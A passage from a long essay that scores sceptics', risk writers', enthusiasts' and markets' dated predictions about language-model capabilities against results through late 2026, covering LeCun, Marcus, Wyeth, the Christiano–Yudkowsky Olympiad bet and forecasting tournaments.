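| The best specialists in every field | Equalled or beat a professional on about 21% of freelance projects | Below |
| The human record | OpenAI's October mathematics results came from an unreleased model | Untested |
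| Learning speed, measured in actions in a new game | Needed fewer actions than the median person | Above |
| Learning speed, measured in text | Leading models train on trillions of tokens; someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years | Below, almost certainly |
| Learning a physical skill | No driving or household results | Untested |

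The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players get no instructions and must work out the goal themselves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. The standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The second seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago.

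The required success rate matters just as much. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Calling either figure human-level would also require knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks.

No person matches the best specialists in every field. An essay summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argues that AGI has arrived, partly because people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models already provide. This is a fair reply to someone who demands expertise in everything before calling a model generally intelligent, but a weaker one to someone who asks whether a model can do a particular job.

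虎嗅网 also argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if it had. But people who define AGI differently could keep arguing no matter what a model did.

### Clarifying a claim or moving it

One way to tell a clarification from a moved claim is to check whether the person stated the standard before the result. LeCun did this with his teenage driver standard. OpenAI's use of "AGI" meets this test less well. Its charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If the freelance projects are a fair sample of such work, Astra is far from meeting that definition. According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he said the term had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

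Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history that may become obvious only in retrospect. On that reading, no test in 2026 could refute it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". By contrast, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch (2026), proposed a test of AGI at the start of 2026 that either a computer or a skilled professional could take, so people can hold him to it when results come in.

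A criticism of a benchmark is legitimate if it would apply just as much had the model lost, even when it is published after the model has won. Declerck and colleagues published their criticism of SuperGLUE two years after a model had passed its human score, but the benchmark's small samples and wrong answers had been there from the start.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gave several reasons in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) why the proof did not show that AGI had arrived. He noted that formal checking is much harder outside mathematics, and that he had predicted in 2024 that it would help mathematics more than other fields, so this standard predates the result. He also argued that an AGI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. This is a good reason not to credit Claude alone, but it is too strict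 as a test of human level, because human mathematicians rely on colleagues' ideas too.

His complaint that a 250,000-page proof is "hardly elegant" is weaker, because the open question was whether the hypothesis is true, and because a much shorter version of the Lean proof appeared three days later.

Yudkowsky says the warning sign he saw in the proof also existed before it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus similarly thinks they work best where results can be checked, but the two disagree about how much that includes. Marcus doubts that the methods will help much in biology, business or robotics, while Yudkowsky thinks they will also make AI better at building AI.

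## Scoring the sceptics' predictions

Marcus was right that formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. Sceptics have made many other predictions since 2022, and most are now old enough to score.

A prediction counts if someone made it in public, on a known date and in words that could turn out to be false. The possible verdicts are failed, held, not yet due and too vague to score. No date can confirm a claim that something will never happen, so it stays "not yet due" unless someone finds a counterexample, in which case it has failed. Predictions about profits, lawsuits or regulation don't count because they aren't about what models can do.

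Each prediction can get two scores, first as a claim about text prediction alone and then as a claim about the systems people call language models, which since 2024 have usually also had a lot of reinforcement learning (RL). A dash marks a reading that the prediction's wording doesn't cover or that nobody has tested. The first column has many dashes because developers rarely publish tests of their largest base models.

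Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, checked a sample of forecasts about that year and found that most had expected too much of AI. She warns that people who make notable short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot. Sceptics also have a built-in advantage, since one who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be wrong at most once.

LeCun and Marcus made most of the predictions below. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made one in a talk that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted. Others come from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, and from two LessWrong posts, *My model of what is going on with LLMs* by the theoretical computer scientist Wyeth (2025) and *A Bear Case* by Thane Ruthenis (2025). The last comes from *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025),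 a commentary from the American research institute RAND.

| Prediction | Made | Text prediction alone | Systems called language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | Failed | — |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | Too vague | Failed |
| Marcus: gains from pure scaling will run out | 2022 | Held, on thin evidence | — |
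| Howard: current language models are "not a path to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) | December 2023 | Too vague | Too vague |
| Marcus: no big advance on GPT-4 in 2024 | March 2024 | Held | Failed in mathematics |
| Marcus: no robust solution to hallucinations in 2024 | March 2024 | Held | Held |
| Chollet: mass-producing papers with language models will slow science | May 2024 | — | Too vague |
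| LeCun: language models will never reason like humans | May 2024 | — | Failed in mathematics |
| LeCun: they will never plan like humans | May 2024 | — | Not yet due |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025, and no system solves more than four of a set of agreed tasks | January 2025 | — | Held |
| Marcus: unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors continue through 2025 | January 2025 | — | Held |
| Wyeth: current training methods will not produce important discoveries | February 2025 | — | Failed |
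| Ruthenis: no known way of improving AI is enough for AGI | 2025 | — | Too vague |
| RAND: no undeniable AI discovery "any time soon" | June 2025 | — | Failed in mathematics |
| Wyeth: measurements of task length will expose recent progress as partly illusory before they reach 8 hours | 2025 | — | Failed |
| LeCun: language models will be largely obsolete within five years | 2025, again in May 2026 | — | Not yet due |
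| LeCun: scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI | Repeated up to 2026 | Not yet due | Too vague |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2025 | — | Not yet due |

### The object on the table

LeCun gave his example to Lex Fridman in January 2022. If he pushes a table with an object on it, it's obvious to anyone that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn this, however powerful it became.

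Physics textbooks do explain why a book moves with a pushed table. In a standard exercise, friction carries a box along on the back of a truck as long as the truck's acceleration is below $\mu g$, where $\mu$ measures how well the two surfaces grip and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 0.4$, the box starts to slide at about 3.9 metres per second squared. A model that learned this rule could work out that the book moves with the table and that plates stay behind when someone whips out the tablecloth.

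GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could answer LeCun's question. It had also learned from human ratings, but the raters are unlikely to have taught it this fact. Right answers from later models are weaker evidence, because the interview is on the web and explains the example. LeCun's prediction failed as he stated it. He later predicted, more carefully, that models will fail in less obvious physical situations, which is hard to score now that developers also train models on images.

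In the same conversation, LeCun described the order in which AI would have to solve its problems. He argued that whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals can't be very complicated, because it evolved within the last million years and involves less than 1% of the genome. Many people think the difference is language and logical reasoning, which he put at number 634 on the list, with the basic physics of the world at number one. He gave no dates to score. But models have since proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove, while LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). If he is right about that, AI reached a late item on his list before the first one.

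### LeCun on human level

LeCun's clearest failed prediction after the table is about reasoning. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that language models would never be able to reason and plan like people. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* (2024) quotes him saying they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". Four months later OpenAI introduced o1, and by the end of 2026 models had settled several famous open questions. Any reasonable definition of reasoning includes proving a theorem. LeCun could reply that the models don't reason *like humans*, but that would make his prediction about style rather than ability.

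LeCun's claim about planning was narrower. He said the models can't plan hierarchically, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals and those into even smaller ones. Agents now complete long software tasks that seem to require this. It's less clear what they can do in physical settings such as a kitchen, and LeCun complained at Brown that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions. One good agent would refute him only if it could plan about as well as people across the kinds of situation he has in mind.

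The larger prediction is harder to define because LeCun has stated it in different ways. On the Big Technology Podcast he said there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". At Brown he extended the claim beyond scaling, calling it "complete BS" that language models would reach human-level intelligence at all. He expects machines to reach that level, but told MIT Technology Review in early 2026 that they will not be built on language models.

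If the claim includes the word "just", today's systems can't refute it, because none of them was produced by scaling alone. If the word is dropped, the score depends on when a system stops being a language model. A developer might start with next-token prediction, add video, then RL, then a module that predicts the results of actions, and end up with a system as capable as a person. Some people would call it a language model with additions, and others would call it the world model LeCun wanted. Both sides could claim to have been right, so the forecast is too vague to score.

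LeCun's claim about obsolescence at least has a deadline. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports his view that the models will be largely obsolete within five years, "except for narrower purposes". He was still at Meta then and left around the end of 2025, so the deadline is the end of 2030 at the latest. He repeated the forecast in May 2026, and counting from then would add some months. The earlier deadline is fairer, because otherwise he could extend it each time he repeated the forecast.

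The exception for narrower purposes could also allow the forecast to be counted as correct under almost any outcome. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) describes LeCun as calling language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence but useful as products. If robots ran on world models in 2030 while language models still did most office work, programming and mathematics, he might call those purposes narrow, though few other people would. A better test would be whether leading developers still begin their general-purpose systems with next-token prediction. Sutton has made a similar forecast with a later deadline, that language models will not represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade, which Taylor lists under 2035.

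### What Marcus meant by a wall

Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so the term covers language models, RL-trained models and most other modern AI. The title is in the present tense, which roughly dates the wall to 2022. In the ordinary sense of the words, the prediction failed, because systems built on deep learning improved a great deal over the next four years.

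In *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, Marcus recalls a more limited claim. He says he predicted from 2022 onwards that *pure scaling* of language models would eventually start to run out. He had argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation, are generalisations that hold for a limited time, not laws of physics. He considered himself vindicated when industry insiders, including Sutskever in comments to Reuters, began to say similar things in late 2024.

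This seems roughly right about where progress came from. The largest gains of 2024 came from RL, not from a much larger base model. But insiders' remarks are not measurements, and Vladimir Nesov suggested in a comment under Wyeth's post that the real test had not yet happened. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. Nesov expected the training systems of 2028 to reach 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>, about 2,000 times as many. In February 2025 no model had used even 100 times GPT-4's computation, so in his view nobody had yet seen a negative result.

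Wyeth had asked where the GPT-5 generation was. Julian Bradshaw, another commenter, worked out the gaps between OpenAI's earlier models:

| Release | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1,020 |

The gap between GPT releases had about doubled each time, so on that pattern GPT-5 would not be late until September 2028. Wyeth answered that doubling gaps would mean progress was slowing to a scale of decades. Ruthenis expected OpenAI to use the name for a combination of existing technologies rather than for a model a hundred times as large as GPT-4. OpenAI released a GPT-5 in August 2025, and Marcus called it underwhelming, but if Ruthenis was right about the name, the model's reception is weak evidence about pure scaling.

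"Diminishing returns", Marcus's other phrase, has an additional problem. The formula that enthusiasts were using in 2020 already predicted them. It makes the loss proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is the computation, so a tenfold increase multiplies the loss by

$$10^{-0.048} \approx 0.895.$$

Each such step lowers the loss by about 10% and takes ten times as much compute as the previous one. Gwern and Marcus could agree on that, but they disagreed about how much each reduction in loss was worth, and the phrase doesn't settle that question. It would have been riskier to predict that the loss would stop following the formula, or that new abilities would stop appearing as the loss fell.

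### Marcus's year-end lists

Marcus's annual predictions are much easier to score. In March 2024 he made seven for that year: many models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance, price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), limited corporate adoption and modest profits. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3.

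The prediction of "no massive advance" needs a larger qualification, starting with o1, which solved about six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. That was more than an incremental change, at least in mathematics. But the gain came from reinforcement learning, so the prediction held as a claim about text prediction alone.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. At least six of the seventeen were about profits, laws, lawsuits, power use or OpenAI's habit of announcing products early, so the score overstates how well he predicted what AI could do.

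Some of his other predictions were also very safe. He wrote that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt" generative AI. One embarrassing mistake in December would have made that true, whether models got half of all questions wrong or one in a thousand. A forecast of the error rate would have been more informative.

Marcus's best prediction gave a number and a deadline. He had just made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about a set of difficult tasks, and he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor scored this prediction independently and judged it correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks.

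He was also right that unreliability would persist, and it has outlasted the year he was predicting. In November 2026, even the best models did not consistently answer Google's easy questions correctly. The best agent still fell short of the human professional on most freelance projects, although it succeeded far more often than the best agent of a year earlier.

He thought, with low confidence, that 2025 might bring no model that everyone saw as a huge leap, but instead models like o1, good at tasks for which developers can create high-quality synthetic data and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He hedged this so much that it could hardly be proved wrong. It fits the uneven abilities of models in 2026, which could prove hard theorems but were near chance at picking the better of two research proposals. Their improvement on freelance work is evidence against the "only slightly better"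 part.

At the end of 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Brockman and Huang have since announced AGI without defining it. Their announcements don't refute his prediction about AGI, but they show that he was wrong about what people would say. He also expected this set of predictions to do worse than the last, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas and might make real progress.

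### Howard and Chollet

Howard said in the talk Willison quoted that nearly everyone, including Altman and LeCun, agreed "LLMs aren't going to make it". He meant the language models of 2023, which he called extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines. Developers made reasoning models by applying RL to base models much like those. His prediction is hard to score because he didn't say which changes would count as leaving the "path", so it's unclear whether RL did.

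Howard said that language models failed terribly at fairly simple graph colouring or stacking problems that require backtracking, unless the problem was similar to something in their training data. He was describing existing models rather than making a forecast, but he identified the right weakness. RL later taught NVIDIA's small ProRL model to solve most graph colouring puzzles on the first attempt. Howard also wondered whether Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, was an attempt to fix this weakness. Press reports later linked Q* to o1, so the fix came from roughly where he had suggested it might.

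In June 2024 he complained that when he explored anything slightly unorthodox, language models "always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs", a remark that Willison (2024) preserved. This is the output version of the objection, based on a researcher's daily work. Later results can't refute the remark as a report of his experience, but they would have refuted it as a claim about a general limit in October 2026, when a model refuted two conjectures that most specialists believed. However, that model had worked at great length on a problem with a checkable answer, which is very different from chatting about an unorthodox idea.

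In a statement of 12 May 2024, also quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that science does not lack verbose papers with little to say, and that using language models to produce a hundred times as many would slow science down. This prediction could be true even if some models also made great discoveries. Nobody has measured a hundredfold increase in such papers or its effect on the pace of science, so there is no verdict.

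Chollet's most important revision came in December 2024, when o3 scored about 76% on the first version of his ARC-AGI test, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. The puzzles are meant to be new to the system, so that memory alone can't solve them. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but argued that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced it. He therefore changed his assessment of the systems and kept his claim about scaling. He was less precise about the AI bubble. Asked in 2025 whether it would burst in 2026, he answered that what can't go on forever eventually stops, which no event in 2026 could contradict.

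### Wyeth's bet on discoveries

In February 2025 Wyeth gave the plainest statement of the discovery version and said what would refute it. He wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite knowing more than any person. He concluded that they lacked some mental functions altogether, and guessed that finding the missing ones would take decades.

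Part of Wyeth's argument was that training on the next token made it essentially impossible for a model to deliberate over many tokens, because each prediction gets a fixed amount of computation. A commenter called hmys pointed out that a model keeps its internal results for every earlier token and can use them later. Training therefore rewards it for computing something now that will help it predict a token a hundred places later. Wyeth agreed that this removed "a fairly load-bearing part" of his view.

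Another commenter then qualified the correction. A result can pass from one token to a later one only by moving up a layer, so no chain of internal steps can be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token goes back in at the bottom layer. A model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write, but up to 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Wyeth understood this but did not expect long written reasoning to work, because he suspected that nobody knew how to train a model to write thoughts that would help it reach a goal. RL on checkable answers turned out to be one way to do that, at least for some problems.

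Abram Demski passed on a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained the likely problem and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist found no trace of the idea online. This would count as at least one insight from a language model. Wyeth later put more weight on whether models could do such things reliably, and Demski reminded him that the post had said it had never happened at all.

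A reader, AnthonyC, objected that almost no humans have done anything important in this sense either. Wyeth mostly agreed, but found the failure more surprising in a model with so much knowledge. He added that many ordinary employees could manage a project lasting a week or a month, which models could not.

AnthonyC then asked what would happen if a model became the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics by the following winter. Wyeth replied that if the result was true and at least somewhat novel, it would "completely change my mind". No such paper had convinced him by the end of 2025. The invariant subspace counterexample of December 2026 easily meets the condition, and the 3SUM algorithm, which a model found on its own, probably does too.

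Wyeth changed his mind before either appeared. In 2025 he had suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory, and that measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, would show this before they reached 8 hours. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, records that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026, up from 6.6 hours for the previous best model. Wyeth conceded a bet with Kokotajlo over these measurements. Kokotajlo said he was sad to have won, because both had hoped he would lose.

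By then Wyeth thought that very short timelines to powerful AI were more likely than not. He wrote that the predictions in his post were probably wrong, but he still defended a related prediction that followed from them, that it would be hard to get models to reason internally instead of in words. Late in 2025 he had written that he had underestimated how far written reasoning would scale and had wrongly doubted that RL would work with the same models that predict text. He had still seen no convincing original insight from the models, and said it would be hard to judge the claims of progress until they began "one-shotting seriously hard problems". OpenAI's October 2026 results, most of them from a single prompt, came less than a year later.

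In June 2025, RAND's commentary doubted that AI would soon produce an "incontrovertible slam-dunk demonstration" of a useful new idea. It added that pure mathematics might be the easiest place to find one, because a computer can verify a new theorem. A computer-verified theorem did provide such a demonstration about sixteen months later, sooner than the commentary expected. The years of argument forecast in its title may still happen in sciences where no program can check the answer.

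Ruthenis expected AI to keep progressing but thought that none of the known ways of improving it would be enough for AGI. He gave no dates and the meaning of "AGI" is disputed, so the forecast is too vague to score. But he said in *A Bear Case* that his other predictions might be invalidated if AI solved mathematics. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but after the Riemann hypothesis it is hard to say that this warning sign is absent.

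### Concessions and claims of vindication

Among these sceptics, only Wyeth has fully conceded. LeCun has made an exception for mathematics and coding without giving up the main claim. nostalgebraist had stopped endorsing some of his doubts by November 2021, before most of the evidence arrived. Marcus admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", whom he had not expected to keep funding OpenAI at such high valuations, but he thinks his technical predictions were largely correct.

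Marcus's main defence is that the systems changed. World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* presents his view that developers are quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis and compensating for its failure behind the scenes. At the end of 2025 he wrote that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, was starting to rise. He had long asked for such systems and didn't invent this standard after the fact, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

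He deserves more credit for AlphaProof than for R1-Zero. AlphaProof fits his description well because it combines a neural network with Lean's exact rules, while R1-Zero fits less well because it used explicit rules only in training. LeCun has less claim to vindication, since neither system has the kind of world model he asked for. Silver and Sutton have the strongest claim, because they asked for RL.

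Anyone using these forecasts to plan would have cared little about which ingredient made AI succeed. Someone who read in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and concluded that AI would not outdo mathematicians by 2026, would have been wrong even if Marcus is right about why AI succeeded.

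## Scoring the forecasts of risk writers, enthusiasts and markets

The sceptics' record is hard to judge without knowing how other forecasters did. Risk writers who rejected the ceiling, enthusiasts, and people who took no side also made forecasts with dates. This section scores those forecasts by the same rule, but gives each one verdict instead of two, because almost none of these people distinguished text prediction from later training.

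Many of them gave probabilities, which a single event can't prove right or wrong. It can show how surprised a forecaster should be, though. If someone gave probability $p$ to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

$$-\log_2 p.$$

A forecast of 50% costs one bit, 25% costs two, and 3% costs about five.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on LessWrong about whether AI would improve along steady trends, as Christiano expected, or in jumps that no trend line predicts. They found one clear, testable disagreement, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking through past exams and seeing how often four correct answers out of six had been enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

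In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) defined the stake as forecasting credit, measured in bits. Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits if none did. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

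In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) answered a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their answers. The gold medals came in July 2025.

| Forecaster | Made | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
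| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 bits |

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Both men had rejected the human-level ceiling, but they could not work out from that when models would reach a given level.

A less famous guess of Christiano's was further off. He thought that by late 2026, programs would solve about 10% of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality. AlphaProof, which doesn't do geometry, had already solved more than half of a set of past Olympiad problems.

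Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. No AI met that condition, but only because of how he had defined "hardest". In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but failed problem 3. Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year.

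### How far they expected GPT-style models to go

Christiano made a broader forecast in the same discussion. He expected the powerful systems of the next ten years to learn mostly by imitating people over short stretches of work, with much less training on long-term results. He thought scaling this up would bring human-level behaviour on short tasks within 10 to 20 years, though that might not be enough to transform the world. The forecast isn't due until 2031 at the earliest. It already looks cautious for written tasks, but not for tasks that depend on seeing well.

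Yudkowsky made fewer forecasts that can be scored. In 2021 he suspected that getting beyond GPT-3 in some ways might need changes to the architecture, and his 2023 argument about text prediction gave no date or level for real models. Both statements are too vague to score. This is consistent with his view that nobody could predict the important jumps from a trend line, but it leaves his record on language models with little more than one bet on mathematics.

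### Gwern and Kokotajlo

In May 2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gave a long list of more specific forecasts for the next two years. A Reddit user reviewed the list in October 2024, and Gwern has added his own verdicts. He says his most important mistake was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out six months after he made the forecasts, and its popularity panicked the companies into doing so.

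Gwern's forecasts about methods were better. He expected more large gains from having models reason in writing and from training them on their own best answers, which conflicts with the supply version of the objection. He also wondered whether automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, since models were getting good at code and could be combined with search. AlphaProof combined similar elements two years later, but Gwern had suggested this only as one possible surprise, so it deserves less credit than a firm forecast.

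Some of his other expectations have not come true. He expected large vision models to resist images altered to fool them, and models to learn continually as a natural result of online training. He now describes the first as unproven and the second as well supported by research but unused in practice. A stricter grader would count both as misses. He also expected no major progress in self-driving cars, which looks too pessimistic now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

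Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct. By its yearly figures, 9 more were ambiguous or partly correct and 7 were wrong. The totally correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when a forecast reaches further ahead.

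His next scenario, *AI 2027*, published with colleagues in April 2025, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the team judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At 80%, two years of predicted progress would take two and a half years.

### Tournaments and markets

The best test of people who hadn't taken a side in the argument began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%.

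| Date | Predicted in 2021 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | — |

So by 2022, models had nearly reached the score predicted for 2025. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They predicted 57.1% for June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of resistance to images altered to fool a vision model, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

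The 2022 result on the MATH benchmark matters for the claimed human-level ceiling because it was achieved without reinforcement learning. Minerva, a Google language model further trained on mathematical text, produced the result by taking a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. Forecasters had underestimated what text prediction could do, years before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became the usual explanation for such surprises.

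Part of the error may have come from low payouts, which averaged about $20 a question, and from Hypermind's interface, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and models had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast in 2022.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecast for June 2023, which he had made after seeing Minerva's score. His forecast was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. He ranked himself about level with the forecasting site Metaculus, followed in order by the 2022 tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. In their first forecast of the 2024 MATH score, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a result above 55%, because they had missed that Minerva had already scored 50.3%.

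That tournament brought together 169 people, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concern AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people had overestimated progress in climate technology, including how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a program that assumed nothing would change.

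Machine-learning researchers made similar errors. In a mid-2022 survey, they expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do a few months later. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked 69 Metaculus forecasts on AI progress and found that they only narrowly beat chance.

The largest public miss was on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz records that the Metaculus forecast was for a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement in November. He adds that this slightly overstates the error, because many users don't update their forecasts. Claude did no better when asked about a proof within a 40-day window. It gave a probability of 0.05%, which corresponds to 11 bits of surprise, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

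Traders then swung the other way, and within a week they raised the price on someone settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction, particularly the 16% chance traders gave to a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026.

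### Bets against fast progress

Two forecasters put money on slower progress. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered in April 2022 to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems
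- an Olympiad gold medal
- a training run that used 10<sup>30</sup> operations or a billion dollars' worth of hardware
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the deadline. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet, but he no longer saw much chance of winning. By the deadline, AI had won Olympiad gold and passed 90% on MATH, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost regardless of the conditions about the robot and the car.

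In a retrospective, Barnett called his bet a really bad one. MMLU scores were already rising quickly, and he estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no real insight. He had also missed that a program could pass the programming tests without being correct. He believed there was a large gap between good test scores and AI that reshapes the economy, and losing the bet doesn't show that he was wrong about that. He had never claimed that models would stop improving.

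Besiroglu then changed sides. In March 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, without human help and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave him 3:1 odds, which makes sense only if Litt put the chance below 25%. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. That was months before the autumn's results, although it isn't clear that any of those results met the bet's condition on cost.

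*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records another bet, against Michael Vassar, with Mowshowitz to judge any dispute. One doubter put the chance at 30–35% for a model that had not trained on past contest questions. The doubter also argued that winning would not show AI had beaten people at mathematics, since proving a major theorem takes different abilities. OpenAI's gold medal met the bet's main condition, and AI met the doubter's higher standard the following year.

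### Enthusiasts who were too early

Other forecasters made the opposite error from the sceptics and expected too much. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) looks back on a 2020 Facebook post that put AGI one to three years away. Part of the reasoning was that whenever someone said GPT-3 couldn't do a task, someone else later found a prompt that made it work. That was a fair reply to hasty claims of failure, but it didn't show that such a prompt existed for every task.

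Taylor collected many later examples. The last three verdicts below rest on results since her review.

| Forecast | Made | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2024 | Mostly failed |
| Aidan McLau: 60% that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 2024 | Did not happen |
| Victor Taelin: by the end of 2025, an AI proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | 2024 | Failed |
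| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Failed in the relevant sense |
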